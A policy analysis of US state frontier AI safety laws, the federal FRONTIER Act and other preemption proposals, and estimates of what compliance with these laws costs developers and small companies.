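The three state frontier laws share most of their text, so Congress could start from wording that developers have followed in California since January 2026. But New York and Illinois took much of their wording from California, so the shared threshold of 10^26 operations is weaker evidence that the number is right than three independent decisions would be.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argued for harmonizing the states' laws. If states adopt the same rules, a developer can do the compliance work once, and nobody has to wait for Congress. But nothing stops states from adding their own requirements later. Illinois added an audit, and New York's new office can write further rules. A federal law could keep the shared rules uniform.

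Two leading developers have asked for something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt. He wanted a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, although it said it preferred federal rules.

OpenAI began by asking for less regulation. In March 2025 it proposed that the White House give companies relief from state AI bills if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. In August it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or an agreement with a federal agency. By 2026 it was backing the Illinois frontier bill as a step toward a national norm.

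Both companies already publish safety frameworks. A federal law modeled on SB 53 would require few changes from them and could protect them from stricter state laws, so their support is weak evidence that such a law would be strict enough.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

Congress first tried to override state AI laws without putting federal duties in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate's version instead tied the moratorium to federal broadband funds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposes preemption, concluded that both versions would curb frontier AI legislation such as New York's RAISE bill and could also have sweeping effects on the regulation of algorithms generally.

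Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. State lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates of both parties had campaigned against the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

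The margin of the vote overstates opposition to preemption. Sen. Blackburn said that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state ones, and she later drafted a bill that would preempt some state law. According to her office, the draft also includes new federal rules on copyright, training data and labels that show where content came from.

House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected, and never put a text to a vote. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later.

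While that attempt was under way, the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, described federal laws and bills that left more room for state law. The Clean Air Act sets a baseline that states may exceed. Two unsuccessful federal privacy bills would have displaced some state privacy laws and preserved others, including consumer protection and civil rights laws. Even the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters of AI preemption cite, displaced state law only on one narrow, clearly defined subject.

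### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed attempt to write the middle view into law when they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. In a Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they wrote that someone would govern AI in any case, and that the question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework.

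The draft would have barred states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). States also could not "continue in effect" such laws, so the ban covered existing ones. It would have expired after three years and would not have applied to laws on the use or deployment of AI.

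The draft paired this ban with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. LawAI describes the draft's transparency and incident-reporting rules as similar to California's and New York's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would have received $100 million a year and overseen independent organizations that check developers' safety work.

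A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) sorted the state laws affected by the bill into two groups. The bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "preempt" AB 2013, California's law on training-data documentation, and part of SB 942, its law on marking AI-generated media. Roll Call pointed out that the bill drew no such distinction. A state would lose its law either way, and "federalize" presumably meant that Congress would replace it with a similar federal duty.

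Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft nearly did so on frontier safety, because it had its own provisions for frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, but it did worse on training data. Steinhauser's complaint that state laws do far more on child safety is weaker, since most state chatbot laws regulate use, which the draft left alone. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the draft feared that courts would not clearly separate rules on use from the rules it preempted.

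Both eWeek and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that this was still a much smaller intrusion than the 2025 moratorium. It also faced opposition from the other direction. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

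Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with four cosponsors, two from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is 74 pages long and covers only catastrophic risk.

Much of it will be familiar to a developer that complies with the state laws. It uses the same computing threshold and defines catastrophe at the same scale. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. The audit terms closely resemble those in Illinois.

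The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways.

- An official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws list topics and leave the content to the developer.
- The theft of a frontier model's weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Every frontier developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for each day it continued. The state penalty clauses cover only large developers.
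- The largest developers would need a licensed verification organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The Illinois auditor only checks whether a company did what it promised.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No state frontier law gives officials such a power.

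The verification organizations would test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge because nobody has good data on either the benefits or the risk. A generous estimate of the benefits could justify a great deal of risk.

The bill also defines large developers differently from the state laws. A company qualifies if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition covers some well-funded startups that the states' revenue test misses, such as one with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over that period. It leaves out some companies that the three states cover, such as one that had $600 million in revenue last year but spent only $800 million on AI in three years.

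The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

### Section 9 and its exceptions

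Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents to governments.

There are four exceptions. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate how deployers and users employ AI, as long as they imposed no duties on developers over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. They could also protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI, and control their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

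The bill as introduced drops the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. Nothing in section 9 expires, so the preemption would last until Congress changed the law. Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at the December panel, but that criticism fits the June draft, not the bill as introduced. For someone who worries about states losing the power to respond to new dangers, the lack of an end date makes the later bill worse, though its preemption covering fewer subjects is an improvement.

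The bill does not define "new". If "new" means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act would survive, and developers would have a fourth set of duties. But New York's office could not add to its rules. If "new" means obligations beyond those in federal law, states would lose at least the parts of their laws that differ from it. The June draft avoided this problem by expressly covering laws that states "continue in effect".

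The sponsors meant to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says they aimed the clause at state frontier statutes, such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The ban on enforcing state requirements, as well as adopting them, suggests the same intent. But judges start from the words of a statute, and a state defending its law would argue that Congress must have included the word "new" for a reason.

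States might also lose authority over models that the federal duties don't cover. Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Michigan's HB 4668 would require frameworks and audits for some models far below that level. A developer could argue that section 9 blocks the Michigan rules, leaving it with no duties. Michigan could answer that the federal bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so section 9 doesn't cover the risks of smaller ones. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the dispute would matter more if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

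Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but the framework, audit and registration duties would begin a year later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and courts read "new" as the sponsors intended, California could no longer enforce its framework duty from that day, but the federal duty would not begin until March 1, 2028. The government would have until August 28, 2027, to set up its system for incident reports. Only the transparency reports on new models would start immediately. AVERI asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would be an easy change to make.

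States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal act. The state could not sue if the U.S. attorney general had already sued over the same violation, and a federal suit filed after the state's would put the state's case on hold.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers. State bans on retaliation would probably survive, because they concern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses. Safety staff in California and Illinois would then keep their protection, but staff elsewhere would gain none from the bill.

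### Trahan's floor

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan outlined a version that changes section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues summarize a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

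The table applies each design to six existing state rules. The entries for the FRONTIER Act assume that courts read "new" as the sponsors intended, and those for the outline assume that it keeps the same three subjects.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety framework (SB 53) | Unenforceable for ten years, with no federal duty | Federal framework duty replaces it | Federal duty with minimum requirements replaces it, after a gap of a year | Stands where it is more protective |
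| New York's 72-hour incident report | Same | Federal incident report replaces it | Federal 72-hour report replaces it | Unclear, because the deadlines are equal |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Same | Federal system of independent verification replaces it | Nearly identical federal audit replaces it | Stands where it is more protective |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | Same | Unenforceable for three years | Stands | Stands |
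| A companion-chatbot law | Same | Stands, unless it regulates training | Stands | Stands |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Same | Mostly stands, but developers might challenge their documentation duties | Stands | Stands |

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both largely end the patchwork of catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers, but neither would do much about the rest of the patchwork. OpenAI would report an escaped model once, to the federal government, but would still have to follow separate rules in California, Oregon and Colorado on break reminders and crisis protocols for ChatGPT. A startup that has never trained a frontier model would gain almost nothing from the FRONTIER Act, because the act would leave in place the laws that trouble startups.

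The FRONTIER Act probably spares AB 2013, because Section 9 covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data in general. Colorado's documentation duties survive for the same reason. By contrast, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording of that act's June draft could preempt several state laws that impose obligations on developers, including the three frontier laws.

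These designs reflect a choice about which part of the patchwork to end. Frontier rules are the easiest to merge because the states already agree on most of them, but for the same reason, merging them saves companies the least work. Chatbot laws differ much more, so a single federal standard would save more work there. But it would also override rules that states regard as ordinary child protection, and few members of Congress want to defend that to voters.

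### Which law is more protective

A federal floor works well when rules differ in only one way. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, so a floor would override California's deadline. Deciding which law is stricter becomes harder when they differ in several ways at once.

The Illinois audit covers several duties besides the safety framework, while the audit in the July federal bill covers only compliance with the framework, so Illinois is more protective on this point. But the bill also requires the largest developers to have a verification organization judge whether their precautions are good enough, which Illinois does not. Each measure also covers some companies that the other misses. To determine which is more protective overall, someone has to decide whether to compare them as wholes or clause by clause.

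If whole laws are compared, the federal bill would probably displace most of the Illinois act, since it is stricter overall. If individual clauses are compared, the extra parts of the Illinois audit would survive, and the developer would have to comply with parts of both statutes. New York's incident rule raises the same problem. Its deadline matches the federal one and its definition of an incident is narrower, but its penalty rises to $3 million for later violations. The federal penalty is $1 million but accumulates daily, so which penalty is tougher depends on how long the violation lasts.

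Congress can leave the decision to the courts, which would take years and might produce different answers in different parts of the country. It can let an agency decide, as it did for financial privacy in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Or federal law can set the criteria in advance. The health privacy rules under HIPAA, for example, preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and list what qualifies, such as giving patients greater access to their own records.

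An agency could decide which state laws should survive faster than a court could, but the Under Secretary for AI Security would answer to the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee. States would hardly trust such decisions to the current administration, which has sued over one state AI law and lobbied against another. A later administration might also reverse those decisions. A statutory definition would be safer, but its drafters would have to predict what kinds of rules states might want for a technology that changes every few months.

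Even a perfect test would leave in place stricter state laws that differ from one another. If one state required auditors to test models for dangerous capabilities and another required reports within 24 hours, both laws would be more protective than the federal law, and a developer would have to satisfy both. Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, has nothing like the Clean Air Act's limit of two sets of standards for new cars.

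The amount of patchwork left under a federal floor therefore depends on how strict the floor is. The FRONTIER Act lends some support to Alan Butler's proposal that Congress match the strongest state protections, because it already goes further than the three state laws on most points, so those laws would add few duties. The industry worries about later years, since a floor lets any state add a requirement at any time, and a developer can never be sure that federal law covers all its obligations.

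A ceiling gives developers that certainty but makes Congress solely responsible for keeping the law up to date. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would prevent state lawmakers from addressing emerging harms in "an era of fast-moving technology". One compromise is an expiration date, which would let states act again if Congress failed to update the law within, say, three years. The June draft included such a clause, but the July bill does not.

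### After the November elections

As of early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will die, and Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill.

She would do so in a friendlier House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than two dozen House members of both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That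 figure combines two issues, and Congress can learn little about what voters want in a frontier safety law from their anger about data centers near their homes.

Democrats can't pass such a law alone, because they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill. In his March framework, he asked for light national rules and an end to state regulation of AI development, which is nearly the opposite of a strict federal law with a floor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes and no Democrat defects. Broad preemption with few federal duties looks no easier to pass, because a Democratic House is unlikely to support it.

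A compromise would probably resemble the July bill more than either side's preferred version, with strict federal duties on frontier developers in return for a federal ceiling on state rules in a few subjects. Both parties have supported that combination once, but Trahan has since moved away from it and the industry has not clearly embraced it. CCIA was not among the nine organizations her office quoted praising the bill. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

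Meanwhile, the states may add to the laws Congress would have to override. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and the new attorneys general may enforce existing consumer law against AI companies more aggressively. If several of these states copy the Illinois law in 2027, more states will share the same core requirements, and a federal version will become easier to write. If they add requirements of their own, developers will have more reason to want a federal ceiling on state rules, but states would have to give up more to accept it.

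## What compliance costs developers

How much a federal ceiling would save developers depends on what each additional state law costs a developer that already complies with the others. Using the cost to a company that starts from nothing would overstate the savings, because a developer that complies with California's frontier law has already done most of the work that New York requires.

For a developer with duties in several states:

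Total cost = shared core + what state A adds + what state B adds + ...

The shared core is the work that all the laws require, such as writing a safety framework. Each later term is the extra work that one more state requires, so work that two states both require counts only once. For instance, New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, so a developer pays once for a faster reporting process.

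If the laws are nested, so that each stricter law contains everything in the milder ones, complying with all of them takes only as much work as complying with the strictest. Suppose three nested laws would take 1,000, 1,200 and 1,500 hours to comply with from scratch. The developer needs 1,500 hours in total, rather than the 3,700 it would take to handle each law separately. The formula gives the same answer, with a core of 1,000 hours and additions of 200 and 300. If two laws conflict, the second can take more work than it would on its own, because the developer has to build another system and keep the two apart.

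Complying with the strictest state law doesn't always satisfy the others. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a share of the regulator's costs, and a developer covered by both laws has to pay both states. Lawyers also have to review each new law, even if it turns out to add no new requirements.

### California's official estimates

The most detailed official estimate covers California's privacy regulations, including its rules on automated decisions, but not its frontier AI law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the regulations would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year after that. More than half of the first-year total was for cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with AI. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835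 million and risk assessments for $207 million.

The agency tried to measure added cost by counting only "regulatory deltas", meaning duties that go beyond existing law. Its baseline partly accounted for privacy laws in other states and abroad.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) explains how the agency's economists reached these numbers. After talking to industry experts, they assumed that risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They priced that time at $56.40 an hour, a blend of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which comes to $6,768 per business. For ADMT they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810. They extrapolated this estimate from what the experts had told them about the other rules. They didn't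 know how many businesses the rules would reach, so they averaged three scenarios in which 25, 50 and 100 percent of them had to comply.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the total was too low because it included only wages and payments to contractors and ignored how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules (CalChamber, 2024). This criticism is fair. If many customers opted out of automated lending decisions, a bank would have to pay people to review their applications, and an estimate of programming time wouldn't include that.

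The agency then cut the rules back in May 2025. It expected the changes to reduce businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, according to the National Law Review (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* cites a direct cost of $1.2 billion after the revision and still argues that the costs outweigh the benefits.

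Some of the savings came from lighter duties. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency limited the ADMT rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also cut some of the required contents of a risk assessment, which it thought would save 10 percent of the hours. Other savings came from changes in how the agency counted costs. It decided that existing law already required every business to follow a cybersecurity framework, so it stopped counting that work as a cost of the new rules. It also spread the first cybersecurity audits over three years, which moved part of the cost out of the first year.

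The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, estimates that the whole package of rules will cost $4.8 billion over ten years. The agency had reason to keep this figure low because it was defending its own rules, while business lobbies had reason to want a high one. The agency also estimated $282 billion in benefits, nearly 60 times the cost, and the only benefit it reports quantifying is a lower risk of cybercrime.

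Most of the AI-related cost falls on businesses that use software to make decisions about people. A model developer pays if it uses software for such decisions, for example in hiring, or sells others a system for making them. The 2025 revision reduced developers' share of the cost by removing some disclosure duties for businesses that train AI.

The final rules also reduce the added cost of California's law by letting a business reuse a risk assessment it prepared for another state, as long as it adds anything California requires that the assessment lacks. The agency cites Colorado's privacy regulations as an example. These are separate from Colorado's ADMT law, and the agency says they "overlap significantly" with California's regulations. A company that already has a Colorado assessment therefore pays only for the additions.

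### Official estimates for frontier developers

The federal government has estimated the cost of a duty much closer to those in the frontier laws. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly survey of AI developers. Companies would have had to notify the bureau if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or had or planned a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about cybersecurity, ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

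The bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Rinehart divides the hours by 15 to get 333 per company, the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had to answer, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another industry group, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also quotes Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, who put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. At 333 hours, that would be more than $1,700 an hour, so she must have assumed many more hours or included other costs. Her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her figure probably doesn't come from a frontier developer's accounts.

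Official estimates of paperwork burdens can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal estimates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that one estimate understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

State budget analyses don't help much in estimating developers' costs, because they generally estimate what a bill will cost the government. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the California Department of Justice's costs at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The analysis covered a July 2025 version of the bill that still required audits, and it gave no figure for developers.

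### Asking chatbots

Rinehart tested the official figures by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each rule.

| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
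| California ADMT rules, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal survey, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

His conclusion that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" is true of the later years of California's risk assessments. But ChatGPT's figure for the federal survey is below the official one, as is most of its first-year range for the ADMT rules. For later years of the ADMT rules, its range of 40 to 150 hours mostly overlaps the official range of 36 to 108.

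The three chatbots also aren't independent experts, because they learned from much of the same public text, including companies' complaints about regulation. Rinehart was inspired by a study in which Park and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,052 real people, based on interviews with them, and measured how closely the simulations matched. Rinehart didn't interview compliance officers and had no record of actual hours to compare with his results. He acknowledges this, calling the estimates "heroic" and a "gut check".

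A bigger problem is that two of his cost ranges are roughly ten times too high, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Using the official numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion in today's money. But those numbers are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which add up to at most $765 million before discounting. His range for the ADMT rules is $18 billion to $28 billion, while the official numbers add up to no more than about $3.1 billion. The same error seems to affect his larger totals, including $210 billion for the ADMT rules at contractors' rates. It doesn't affect his estimates of hours.

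Three months later, Rinehart used the same method on New York's frontier bill. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports chatbot estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at predicting them.

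A single run by Claude, posted online as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, breaks such an estimate down by duty.

| Duty | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 |
| Records | 200–300 | 100–150 |
| Publication and government filings | 150–200 | 60–80 |
| Work with outside auditors | 300–400 | 200–280 |
| Incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 |
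| Whistleblower program | 200–250 | 60–80 |
| Legal and compliance support | 400–500 | 200–250 |
| Duties before training, if they apply | 150–200 | 50–75 |
| Actual sum of these items | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 |
| Total that Claude gave | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 |

Claude's totals don't match its own items. The first-year total is 200 hours too high, and the total for later years is at least 400 hours too high.

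The run also covers an early version of the bill, which included audits and a whistleblower program that the final act lacks. Without them, the total is 1,400 to 1,950 hours in the first year. That range still isn't an estimate for the current law, because it leaves out newer duties such as registration and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Claude's estimate also seems to assume that the company has no safety protocol yet. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, argued that most AI companies would not have to change much. He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic do already publish safety frameworks. For companies like these, complying with even the first state law costs less than that estimate.

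### Two figures from Europe

Writers on the cost of AI regulation often quote two European figures, €400,000 per system and 17 percent of development cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives both as estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats them, crediting the 17 percent to Laurer and colleagues (2021) and the €400,000 to Koh and colleagues (2024).

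Both numbers are maximums, and the €400,000 applies only to some types of AI system. The meaning of the 17 percent has also changed as people repeated it. Yew and colleagues describe it as a cost on top of development, while Marino and Lane describe it as a share of the system's total expense. If compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of development, it makes up only 14.5 percent of the total.

More important, the 17 percent figure dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Lawmakers added its rules for general-purpose models later, so the estimate can't include them. The proposal's main duties covered matters like data quality and human oversight, and applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties have more in common with Colorado's original AI Act than with the frontier laws.

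A percentage of development cost is also a poor measure of compliance costs for frontier models. Seventeen percent of a $1 billion training run is $170 million, but writing a safety framework for that model doesn't take ten times as long as writing one for a model that cost $100 million. The two European figures agree only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop, far below the $100 million training cost in SB 1047's main threshold.

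### The cost of three frontier laws

None of these estimates comes from a frontier developer's accounts, so any total for California, New York and Illinois depends on assumptions. The example below uses four assumptions.

- The first law takes 2,800 hours, the top of Claude's first-year range.
- Each of the other two laws adds 20 percent, or 560 hours.
- An hour costs $200. Rinehart's contract rates are $148 for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for front-end engineers.
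- The developer has $500 million in annual revenue, about the least that a large frontier developer can have.

| How the laws overlap | Hours | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second and third laws add nothing | 2,800 | $560,000 | 0.11% |
| **Each adds 20 percent** | **3,920** | **$784,000** | **0.16%** |
| Each adds 50 percent | 5,600 | $1.12 million | 0.22% |
| The developer complies with each law separately | 8,400 | $1.68 million | 0.34% |

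In the main case, the second and third laws together cost $224,000, or less than 0.05 percent of revenue. The developer would save roughly that much if Congress replaced all three laws with one similar federal law, but it would still pay the other $560,000.

The 20 percent is a guess. In Claude's estimate, work with auditors takes about 14 percent of the first-year hours, so 20 percent is plausible for Illinois, which adds an audit and registration. But the 2,800 hours already include an audit, which California doesn't require. The example therefore counts the audit twice and probably overstates the total.

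The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact hours. Claude's estimate for the federal survey was more than three times the official one. If compliance took three times the hours assumed here, it would cost $2.35 million, or 0.47 percent of revenue. Compliance would have to take 25,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time employees, to cost the developer 1 percent of its revenue.

Laws in more states would raise the total slowly. If ten more states passed frontier laws and each added another 20 percent, the developer would spend $1.9 million, or 0.38 percent of revenue. If those states copied Illinois's law word for word, each would add little beyond the filing, any fees and a legal review.

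### What the hours leave out

The example covers only the developer's own staff time, not the auditor's fee. Five auditors working for three months at $400 an hour would charge about $1 million, more than the example's total. Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so their real price isn't known yet.

Engineering could cost more than paperwork. A developer may need better monitoring to notice an incident in time to report it, or stronger security for its model weights. The frontier laws leave most of these choices to the developer, so the added engineering cost depends on what it promises in its framework and how much of that it would have built anyway.

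The frontier laws could also delay a model's release if the developer hasn't finished its transparency report by the planned date. If the new model would bring in an extra $100 million a year, a one-week delay would postpone about $1.9 million in revenue, more than twice the cost of the paperwork for all three laws.

A developer's legal exposure grows with the number of states even when its compliance work doesn't. It can publish one safety framework for all three states, but if it breaks a promise in that framework, each state can seek its own penalty. A first violation can cost up to $1 million in each state, so the three penalties could total $3 million, almost four times the cost of the paperwork. But a careful developer may never pay a penalty. If it had a 5 percent chance of a $1 million penalty in a given year, the expected cost would be $50,000.

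### Small companies and product laws

The example also leaves out state laws on chatbots, AI-generated media and automated decisions. In its final estimate for California's rules on automated decisions, the California Privacy Protection Agency expects a small business to pay $6,058 to $38,225 at first and $16,377 a year after that. For a typical business, the initial cost can reach $65,312 and the annual cost is $20,431. The small business's annual cost is about 80 percent of the typical one's, which fits Kristian Stout's argument that compliance costs are largely fixed. But these figures come from assumptions about hours, not from companies' records, and they include cybersecurity audits.

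For a company with $2 million in revenue, spending $16,377 to comply with one state's rules would take about 0.8 percent of revenue. That is five times the share that the large developer in the example spends on three frontier laws.

Legal research adds to the cost of compliance. Suppose a startup with $2 million in revenue offers a companion chatbot in twelve states, and a lawyer charging $200 an hour needs 40 hours per state to work out the requirements. The startup would spend $96,000, or 4.8 percent of its revenue, before changing its product. A trade association could lower this cost by doing the research once and sharing it with its members.

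Morgan Stevens of the App Association, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, opposes a patchwork of state laws. But Stevens, quoted by S&P Global, concedes that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

Users can sue for $1,000 per violation under California's and Oregon's chatbot laws. If 500 claims succeeded, the startup would owe $500,000, which is a quarter of its annual revenue and more than five times what it spent researching all twelve laws.

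## Whether differing state laws slow AI development

Opponents of the patchwork claim that state laws reduce investment, new companies, product launches and the use of AI. Most of these effects would not appear in compliance budgets. If a developer keeps a product out of a state or launches it six months late, its compliance costs don't include the lost sales. If investors turn down a startup because they can't judge its legal risks, the public loses a product without knowing it.

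When a product is kept off the market, the loss counts against the patchwork only if it comes from differences between state laws. A strict national law can also keep a product off the market, and it would do so in all fifty states. Much of the argument against the patchwork does not separate the effect of differing laws from the effect of regulation itself. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), for example, argues against state rules using existing research on regulation and innovation. That research may give lawmakers reasons to avoid a rule, but those reasons apply to Congress as much as to the states.

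### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast cited the figure a year later and noted that it depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts.

1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or $1.3 trillion over ten years.
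2. Workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Preemption would raise the use of AI at these firms by 20 percent.
4. CCIA multiplies the two percentages to get a 3 percent gain in productivity, and assumes that contractors would cut their prices by the same amount.

The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue.

1. AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035.
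2. The gain starts in 2027 at $47 billion and grows to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.2 trillion.
3. The government collects 17.3 percent of that in taxes, its historical average.
4. The whole gain depends on preemption.

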